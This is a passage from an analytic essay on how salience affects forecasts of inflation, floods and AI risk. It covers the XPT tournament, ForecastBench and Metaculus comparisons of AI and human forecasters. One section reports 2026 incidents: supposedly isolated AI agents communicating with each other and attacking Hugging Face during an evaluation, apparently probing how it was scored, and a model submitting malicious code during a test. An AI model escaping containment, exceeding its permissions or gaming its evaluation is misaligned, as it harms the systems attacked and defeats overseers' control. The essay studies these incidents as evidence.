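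Experiments on the forecasters would best separate these explanations. LEAP could show a random half of its panel the newest published figure and the other half an older one. If the gap between the two groups' forecasts were as large as the panel's usual error, poor data would be the main cause. LEAP could also test the learning account by comparing people who entered the field before and after 2020. A slowdown in AI progress would help too, because forecasters who are always cautious would still predict too little progress or be about right, while those who rely on recent experience would predict too much, expecting the pace of 2026 to continue.

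### Whether accuracy now predicts accuracy on AGI

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards any particular view, so picking the best short-term forecasters does not currently lead to one answer. These forecasters may still be better at long-term questions, such as when AGI will arrive, but nobody can test that yet. Many of the 38 questions also concerned rare events that did not happen, and getting those right is weak evidence that somebody understands AI.

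Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some people with later dates expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly for AGI timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031. According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference between them is their view of how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

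Recent tests support some of the doubt. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Someone who underestimated benchmark scores for 2026 may therefore still be right about AGI, if models improve much more slowly at work that requires judgment than they do on benchmarks.

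Many more of the XPT's questions come due in 2030, the next chance to check its forecasts. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. If he does, both groups will have very bad Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, their scores of 0.0001 and 0.0081 will both look excellent, even though the experts thought the event nine times as likely.

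## Estimates of catastrophic AI risk without past cases

The XPT's participants also estimated how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These estimates are harder to judge than AGI timelines. Forecasters who predict when AGI will arrive can check their reasoning along the way against benchmark scores and time horizons. AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so people have no past cases to count and little to recall except stories.

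Scoring also can't show which extinction forecasts are better. No one could score them after an extinction, and if humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance and one who gave it 0.38% will both have nearly perfect Brier scores.

Statisticians do have a standard rule for learning the yearly rate of a rare event:

estimated rate = (events seen + *a*) ÷ (years watched + *a* + *b*)

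Here *a* and *b* represent the observer's initial belief, as if she had already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* years. One observer might start as if she had seen one catastrophe in 100 years (1% a year), and another as if he had seen one in 10,000 (0.01%). After ten years without a catastrophe, her estimate is 1/110, or 0.91% a year, and his is 1/10,010, or still about 0.01%, so their disagreement has barely narrowed.

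Forecasters therefore rely on arguments, which can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk is the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. When the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation is a poor guide to the actual risk. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If their reasoning has a 99% chance of being sound, and we guess that the risk is 0.1% if it isn't, the total risk is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

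### The estimates, and four months of argument

Rose Hadshar gives the final medians in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts in this table are the tournament's 30 or so AI specialists.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI (over 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
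| Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely on events with past cases to count. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' probability for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was about twice the superforecasters'. Their probability was almost six times as high for a catastrophe from AI, and eight times as high for extinction from AI.

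Part of the gap between superforecasters and experts is about when AGI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070. Experts put it at 2%, or 6% on the same assumption. A person who held both of the superforecasters' beliefs could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% × 1% = 0.225%. If AI progress since 2022 has persuaded her that the chance is 60%, she should now put extinction at 0.6% or more, even if she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before.

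Argument changed people's forecasts very little. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares participants' private initial forecasts with their final ones. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points but only narrowed from twelvefold to eightfold as a ratio. Karger reads little into even this change, because the participants were talking to each other and reading the same news. In some exchanges they never discussed evidence, as when an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion proves nothing.

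Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation once they run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI fit that account, since their forecasts were extreme for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

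For the long-range forecasts, the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. Participants who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. I would not rely on this pattern. Five people is a very small sample, and superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

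A later project by the institute brought together 22 people, a worried group who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and sceptics who put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours each on the question and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so the sceptics mostly expect the danger to come later. Salience can explain little of a dispute between people who have spent that long on the same arguments. Karger suspects a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is.

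### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The institute later showed the same people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in N". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

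| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in N", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. Respondents' opinions of AI had not changed by that much between the two questions.

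The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A follow-up suggests the examples did. When researchers removed the least likely ones, several people moved their estimates to the lowest number left on the list. They seem to have been ranking AI extinction as the least likely event they could see. The percentage format pushes estimates up, because someone who means "hardly possible" and is thinking in whole percentages will write 1% or 2%. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling interviewers that she was an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

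Neither answer is correct. Researchers could learn which format works better by testing both on dangers with known rates, such as lightning or bee stings, and Karger's colleagues had begun to do so in 2024. Nobody had yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. They probably have firmer views and more practice with small probabilities, so it should move them less. But even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would change their estimates by a factor of 600, and the two groups differ by only a factor of about eight.

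Forecasters' rankings of the risks may be more reliable than their probability estimates. When the XPT's participants divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### What homeowners do after a flood

Flood insurance is a measured case of people's attention to a rare danger changing while the danger stays much the same. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) used records of policies sold under the US federal programme to follow communities before and after large floods. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy, and the government sets the price by flood zone, so a flood doesn't raise the price. The official flood maps barely changed over the period, and a statistical test showed no sign that a flood in one year made another more likely in the next. A flood therefore gave homeowners who had read the map little reason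 to change their minds about buying insurance.

Gallagher compared each community with itself in the year before its flood, controlling for statewide changes in each year. The number of flood insurance policies per person was flat before the flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later, then fell. After nine years, he could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. The rise was the same after cheap and costly floods. When a community flooded again, the same spike and decline followed.

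News coverage also increased insurance purchases. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community. Stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. Viewers responded just as strongly when the flood was far away, and no less when the flooded county had a very different flood history from their own. They were reacting to the coverage, whether or not the flood was relevant to their own flood risk.

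Availability would explain all of this, as Gallagher says. So would a duller account, in which people count correctly but only know about the floods they have lived through. The median county had three declared floods in 18 years, or one in six. Suppose two residents use the rule given earlier, and both start as if they had seen one flood in six years (*a* = 1, *b* = 5). One has studied 50 years of records, with eight floods in them. The other moved in five years ago and has seen none:

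| Estimated yearly chance of a flood in the county | Before the flood | After it | After nine more dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 50 years of records | 16.1% | 17.5% | 15.2% |
| Knows only her own years there | 9.1% | 16.7% | 9.5% |

The newcomer's estimate almost doubles after the flood and then falls back, much as insurance sales rise and fall. Her estimate just after the flood matches the true rate of one in six, while her estimates in the dry years are too low. Gallagher similarly concludes that people who discount old floods will mostly be underinsured and would probably benefit from policies that run for several years. The television viewers hundreds of miles away are more likely to overreact.

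No one has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people who judge by what they have seen will tend to put the risk too low, like the students who never drew the rare payoff. After a vivid incident their estimates should jump, and if nothing else happens they should fall back over some years, whether or not the danger has gone. Most people will learn of the incident through the news, so the closer comparison is with viewers who saw floods on the news but were not flooded themselves, and who showed little sense of which floods were relevant to them.

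### Polls around the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. In the same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

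By 22 September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) had reported that worry about AI was at a record high. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

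These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's poll of late 2025, in which fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals or terrorists using it. Anthropic had people pick their worries from a list of 20 harms, and the autumn pollsters asked other questions, so the difference would reflect the wording as much as any change of mind. No one appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of the probability that people give to an AI catastrophe. The Reuters report is the best sign that worry rose, but the rise can't be attributed to the incidents, because the Navier–Stokes proof also came in September and Landymore credits the warnings of AI companies' own leaders.

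The Quinnipiac poll is mild evidence against a simple salience explanation. The summer's incidents involved AI agents doing things nobody had asked for, so if those memories dominated people's fears, worry about rogue AI should have overtaken worry about misuse. Respondents were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, and a second round with the same list of harms would test the explanation properly. Finding out whether the worry fades will take longer, since flood insurance take-up peaked a year after the flooding.

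### How much one incident should change an estimate

An AI incident can be real evidence, so a jump in worry after one doesn't prove bias. How much a forecaster's estimate should rise depends on how many times more likely the incident was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who puts the risk at 3% has odds of 3 to 97, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 9 to 97, or about 8.5%.

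The chances in the first two columns are invented, and the starting points are the XPT medians for extinction by 2100:

| Chance of the incident if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 0.38% becomes | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.46% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 3.7% | 23.6% |

The July breakout taught almost nothing to someone who had expected agents to break out of a test sooner or later, whether the future was safe or dangerous, but it taught a lot to someone who thought well-run laboratories would never let it happen. In the middle row of the table, both people update perfectly on the same event, yet the gap between their estimates grows from 2.6 points to 7.4, which is awkward for anyone studying polls.

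Breaking the risk into steps limits how far the summer's incidents should raise an estimate. Hadshar's post quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates for the period up to 2070. He gave 65% to highly capable, strategically planning AI systems becoming feasible, and 80% to strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to it being much harder to build such systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in those ways and causing enormous damage. The product is about 14%. The incidents bear mostly on the third step. Raising it from 40% to 70% lifts the total to 24%, and raising it to 100% lifts the total only to 34%, two and a half times the original estimate. A reader of Carlsmith who went from 14% to 80% in August must also have changed her mind about other steps, or been swayed by the story. METR found that the agents'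 actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, which is stronger evidence of weak containment than of any intent to harm people.

People can also commit to an update before anything vivid has happened. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk from AI. In the 22-person project, the sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Such a finding would be more alarming than most incidents, and the sceptics said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10.

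It can also be reasonable for an estimate to fade. Flood risk stayed constant, but laboratories can fix what went wrong, and a year without an incident is evidence of lower risk. Suppose the 60% and 20% in the middle row are yearly chances of an incident. A year without one then has a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't, which halves the odds of catastrophe. The forecaster who went from 0.38% to 1.1% should be back at 0.57% after one such year and at 0.29%, below her starting point, after two. That holds only if she would hear about any incident. If agents can break out without anybody noticing, or companies can keep it secret, a year without reported incidents is much weaker evidence, and her estimate should stay up for longer.

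## Human crowd forecasts as the yardstick for AI forecasting systems

Unlike questions about extinction, most forecasting questions get an answer within months, so researchers can use them to test how well AI systems forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. An AI system's score therefore only makes sense next to the score of a group of people whose ability readers roughly understand. On some questions, researchers have also used a human forecast as the answer when scoring AI systems.

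### Where ForecastBench gets its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public. Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2024) with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, and collected human and AI forecasts on 200 of them. By October 2025, the institute was asking 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are dataset questions and half are market questions.

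Software writes the dataset questions from public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average, and another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The data on the resolution date determine the answer. Forecasters also see the current value, so they don't have to rely on memory, and salient experiences have less room to skew their forecasts than when shoppers are asked about inflation.

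Even a recorded value can depend on human opinion. One question was whether the Cleveland Fed's estimate of expected inflation over 30 years would rise within a year. That estimate relies partly on survey forecasts, so anyone answering was partly forecasting other people's forecasts.

Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet or forecast on events. They cover subjects such as war casualties, bird flu and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Some take years to resolve, but the benchmark needs scores sooner.

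### When the crowd's price is the answer

According to the team's conference slides, ForecastBench (2025), their solution at the time was to score each market question against the crowd's current forecast until the question resolved, and against the real outcome after that.

Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20% chance. One model forecasts 70%, another copies the crowd, and a third answers 50% to everything. The crowd slowly changes its mind, and the event happens. These are the squared errors for each model's original forecast:

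| Stage | Answer used for scoring | Model that said 70% | Model that copied 20% | Model that said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 20% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Three months later | 40% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Six months later | 80% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Event happens | 100% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

At first, the best of the three forecasters has the worst score, and the one that copies the crowd has a perfect score. The order reverses only when the crowd moves to the best forecaster's view or the question resolves, which could take years for a question about 2030.

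When the crowd's forecast is right, a model's squared gap from it measures the model's accuracy without depending on the luck of whether the event happened. But if an event's true chance is 50% and the crowd says 20%, a model that says 50% scores 0.09 and a model that copies the crowd scores 0, where lower is better. Scored against outcomes, they would average 0.25 and 0.34. Scoring against the crowd therefore rewards models for sharing its errors, including those that come from salience.

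### What a market score measures now

ForecastBench appears to have stopped counting open questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's public scoring code and reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 resolved questions of the 90 market questions in the human set.

The crowd still matters, because the main leaderboard now subtracts the crowd's squared error on each question from the forecaster's, and lower scores are better. In the example above, the model that said 70% would get 0.09 − 0.64, or −0.55, and the copier would get 0. A forecaster who is right where the crowd is wrong now gets a much better score, though only after the question resolves.

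Dominus checked whether forecasters add anything to the market price in their instructions, which dates from ten days before forecasts are due. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. That standard is slightly harsh because the due-date price is newer than the one forecasters saw. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it.

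The leaderboard reports these results on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds describe in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80, and answering 50% to every question gives 50. ForecastBench's own test models score 51.5 on market questions when they don't see the market price, barely better than answering 50%. They score 68.1 when they see the price, but repeating the price as the forecast would score 70.9.

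The superforecasters saw the market price too. One wrote in a rationale, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median beat the market on the 57 resolved questions, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100. But their forecasts are not an independent human opinion, because they started from a price set by another human crowd.

### From 0.081 against 0.101 to a tie

ForecastBench has changed its main measure since 2025, so these figures are comparable within a row but not always between rows:

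| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score, all questions (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Brier score, all questions | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

In October 2025 the best AI forecasting system was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd from second a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues reported that part of GPT-4.5's skill came from copying market prices, since its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

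By July 2026, several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically tied with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

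The institute had projected this date twice by extending a straight line through past scores. In October 2025 it projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, and in March 2026, with more data, it projected May 2027. AI systems matched them well before either date, though within the wide range of uncertainty around each. Extrapolating past progress again gave too late a date, even when done by people who measure that progress professionally.

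The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although they had not made a new forecast since July 2024. ForecastBench calculates the index by adding back the market's average error over all its questions, and that average rose by 37% as harder questions came in. The change lowers everybody's index, so it doesn't explain why Cassi moved ahead, but it does mean that the fall isn't evidence of a decline in human skill.

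Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. The institute itself warns that its comparison grows less reliable over time. The AI systems and the superforecasters mostly answered different questions, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked alone and under time pressure, with about eight people on each question. Good Judgment's own projects usually use 16 or more, who discuss their forecasts and update them.

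A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post pointed out that the benchmark favours the humans by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least update the human baseline.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which people and AI bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that bots also answered. Metaculus chooses its professionals for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It chose the bot team by ranking all the bots on 198 other questions and taking the top ten, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot into the team. The professionals had three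 days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots so they could not copy them.

For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is:

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the outcome ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

In spring 2025, the bots' average score was about −20, which is what they would get for giving 41% to an outcome that happened when the professionals gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their average was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score of −0.26 is like giving the outcome 49.9% instead of the professionals' 50%, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

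Teams can tie even when their members aren't equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. Who is in a crowd also matters more than its size. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the best ten.

Bots have also won an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter individually. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places. When the cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year before his August article that language models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but he compares cup results to exhibition matches because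 the cup is not a strict head-to-head test.

### Which people count as "human level"

A system that matches "humans" may have matched the median member of the public, an open crowd on a forecasting site, or a few selected professionals, depending on the benchmark. Salience probably affects these groups differently.

The public's median forecast is the easiest human benchmark to beat and the most exposed to errors from personal experience, since taking a median doesn't remove an error that most people share. An AI system that beats the public on a question about a frightening event may therefore have shown only that it avoided a bias the public got from news coverage.

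Open crowds are more skilled, and their members choose which questions to answer. The Metaculus Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This helps when news is informative, but if a striking event brought in a wave of worried forecasters, the weighting would make the median jump further. In prediction markets, people lose money when they are wrong, but this doesn't always prevent such jumps. Good Judgment says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to Federal Reserve rate rises, while its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

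A single success that a company picked for its own newsletter is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how professional forecasters are selected. Most forecasting questions resolve as "no" (67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring bot tournament did), so people who discount dramatic news build good records. Discounting dramatic news hurt superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Professionals selected this way are therefore a good standard for testing whether an AI system overreacts to vivid events, but a worse one for testing whether it notices when such an event is the start of something new.

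Bots can pick up the habit from their instructions. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Bots also read the same news as people. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations listed market trackers among its main sources.

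Comparing human and AI forecasts can't reveal a mistake that both make. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that earlier in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI's solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, came out. Both forecasts get a Brier score of 0.90 on that question, so the comparison is a tie, and an AI rated "human level" on such questions may just be as wrong as the humans. Alexander thinks forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down on AI progress, though he notes that some experts disagree.

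### Language models as survey respondents

Some research aims to predict what people will say, so the human answer is correct by definition. For example, economists have begun to test whether language models could stand in for household survey respondents. A useful stand-in would have to reproduce the public's errors, including those that come from its attention to grocery prices.

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), Anesti, Hill and Joseph at the Bank of England used GPT-3.5 to simulate people who had answered the Bank's survey. GPT-3.5 is an early OpenAI model whose training data end in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation. For each respondent, the researchers told the model to pretend to be someone of the same age, sex, income, education, class, region and type of housing. They then gave it recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything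 else, and asked how much prices had changed over the past year.

In February 2023 the simulated people put inflation at 9.4% on average, close to the real respondents' 8.6% and the official 9.2%. The averages matched partly because the researchers had tuned the randomness of the model's answers to fit an earlier round of the survey. But the correlation between a person's answer and her simulated twin's was about zero.

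Anesti and colleagues then varied one inflation rate at a time to see how much the model's answer changed. They also used years of earlier surveys to estimate how much the real average had moved with food prices.

| Prices | Share of the official basket | Rise in GPT-3.5's answer per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77 |

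GPT-3.5 reacted to food prices about four times as strongly as food's share of spending justifies. People reacted by about 0.31 points, or nearly twice food's share. The model's bias was therefore in the same direction as the human bias and roughly twice as large, although the two estimates come from different methods and the human one comes from calmer years.

The model did not reproduce the effect of age on people's answers. Real people aged 55 to 64 put inflation about 5 points higher than those aged 16 to 24, while their simulated counterparts put it slightly lower. Official data also show slightly lower inflation for the older group, so the model was closer to the official figures than to the people it was imitating. Anesti and colleagues suggest that older people give higher estimates because they remember earlier inflation. Telling the model to answer as an older person evidently did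 not reproduce the effect of those memories.

Later OpenAI models showed an effect similar to salience. When the prompt gave no price information, their answers rose by about 3 points for each later year of release, even among models with the same official training cutoff. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on human feedback made the models reflect the public's preoccupation with inflation. A survey simulated with the newest model could therefore have shown perceived inflation rising while actual inflation was falling quickly.

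GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models do better when they are given more information about each person. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks from six American surveys, including the Michigan and New York Fed questions on inflation. Each model received a household's characteristics, its recent answers and the state of the economy, and predicted the household's next answer. On numerical questions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had an average error 12% smaller than a rule that assumes no change, compared with 19% smaller for a conventional statistical model trained separately for each task. The language models did as well on surveys from after their training data ended, so they were not simply repeating memorized answers.

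The models were worse at recognising how little people change. When households divided probability among possible outcomes, such as ranges of inflation, no model predicted their answers better than simply assuming they would repeat their previous ones, partly because 27% of households did exactly that. The models also expected people to react too strongly to events. Asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, households gave a median answer of 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A central bank that tested an announcement on a simulated public might therefore see a stronger reaction than the real public would have.

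Training on real answers helped a great deal. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model on about 100,000 survey responses, and the average of 16 of its predictions for each question slightly outperformed Fable 5.1 on numerical tasks of the kind the model had trained on. But the training responses and the previous answers in every prompt came from people, so the method can extend a survey but can't replace it. In spring 2020, American households raised their inflation forecasts before official inflation moved. A model working from old answers and the last four quarters of official figures would probably not have predicted that increase.

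## Ways to reduce the effect of salience on elicited forecasts

Survey designers can try to weaken the influence of whatever a respondent happens to remember. Most tests of ways to do this concern inflation, because researchers can show people a correct figure and measure how far their forecasts move.

### Showing people the facts

Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) ran experiments in the United States, where inflation was below 2%, and in Argentina, where it was above 20%. Some respondents saw inflation statistics and others saw a table of price changes for supermarket products. People moved their forecasts towards what they saw, and the Americans gave less weight to their earlier beliefs than the Argentines did, probably because people have little reason to track inflation when it is low. But respondents who saw the statistics still gave weight to supermarket prices.

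The researchers also interviewed shoppers leaving supermarkets in Buenos Aires and asked what the products they had just bought used to cost. The price changes people remembered had almost no relation to the actual ones, yet people who remembered larger rises expected more inflation. Faulty memory may be one reason why actual grocery prices explained so little of the forecasts in the Nielsen panel. Because people remember past prices so poorly, asking respondents to think carefully about prices they have paid is unlikely to help.

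A larger experiment shows how long a correction lasts. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018. They asked for an inflation forecast, gave each person one of eight pieces of information or none, and asked again. Then they repeated the question three and six months later. The table shows how far forecasts moved compared with the group that read nothing, in percentage points:

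| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year was 2.3% | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Federal Reserve's target is 2% | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Federal Reserve forecasts 1.9% | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The Federal Reserve's full policy statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the same decision | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
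| Petrol prices have risen 6.4% or 11% in three months | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| The US population grew 2% in three years | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

Giving people a single number worked about as well as giving them the whole policy statement, and the effect of every message had almost gone after six months because people forgot what they had read. (The researchers regard the +0.20 in the first row as a fluke.) Those who read the inflation target could recall little of it after three months and almost nothing after six.

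The population figure was a placebo unrelated to inflation. It still lowered forecasts by about 0.2 points, so perhaps a fifth of the effect of the inflation facts came from people seeing a small percentage just before they answered.

The sentence about petrol was also true, but it changed people's forecasts more than any of the others, and in the wrong direction. Petrol takes about 5% of household spending, so those price rises would add between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points to a household's costs, but people raised their forecasts by 1.5 points. A fact helps only if it is representative of what the question asks about. A survey about AI that opens with a sentence about the latest mathematical proof may skew forecasts in the same way.

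Because the effect fades, Coibion and colleagues conclude that a central bank trying to change public beliefs would have to keep repeating the message. Fading is much less of a problem for a survey designer, who can put the figure right above the question. But showing the figure changes what the survey measures. If a central bank wants to know which beliefs households are acting on, it should leave the figure out, because most households have not seen it.

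The source of a figure matters too. The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the policy statement, and respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends and family. The article's content also differed somewhat from the statement's, so distrust may not explain the whole gap. Still, respondents may discount an AI company's own test results.

### Asking about "inflation" or about "prices"

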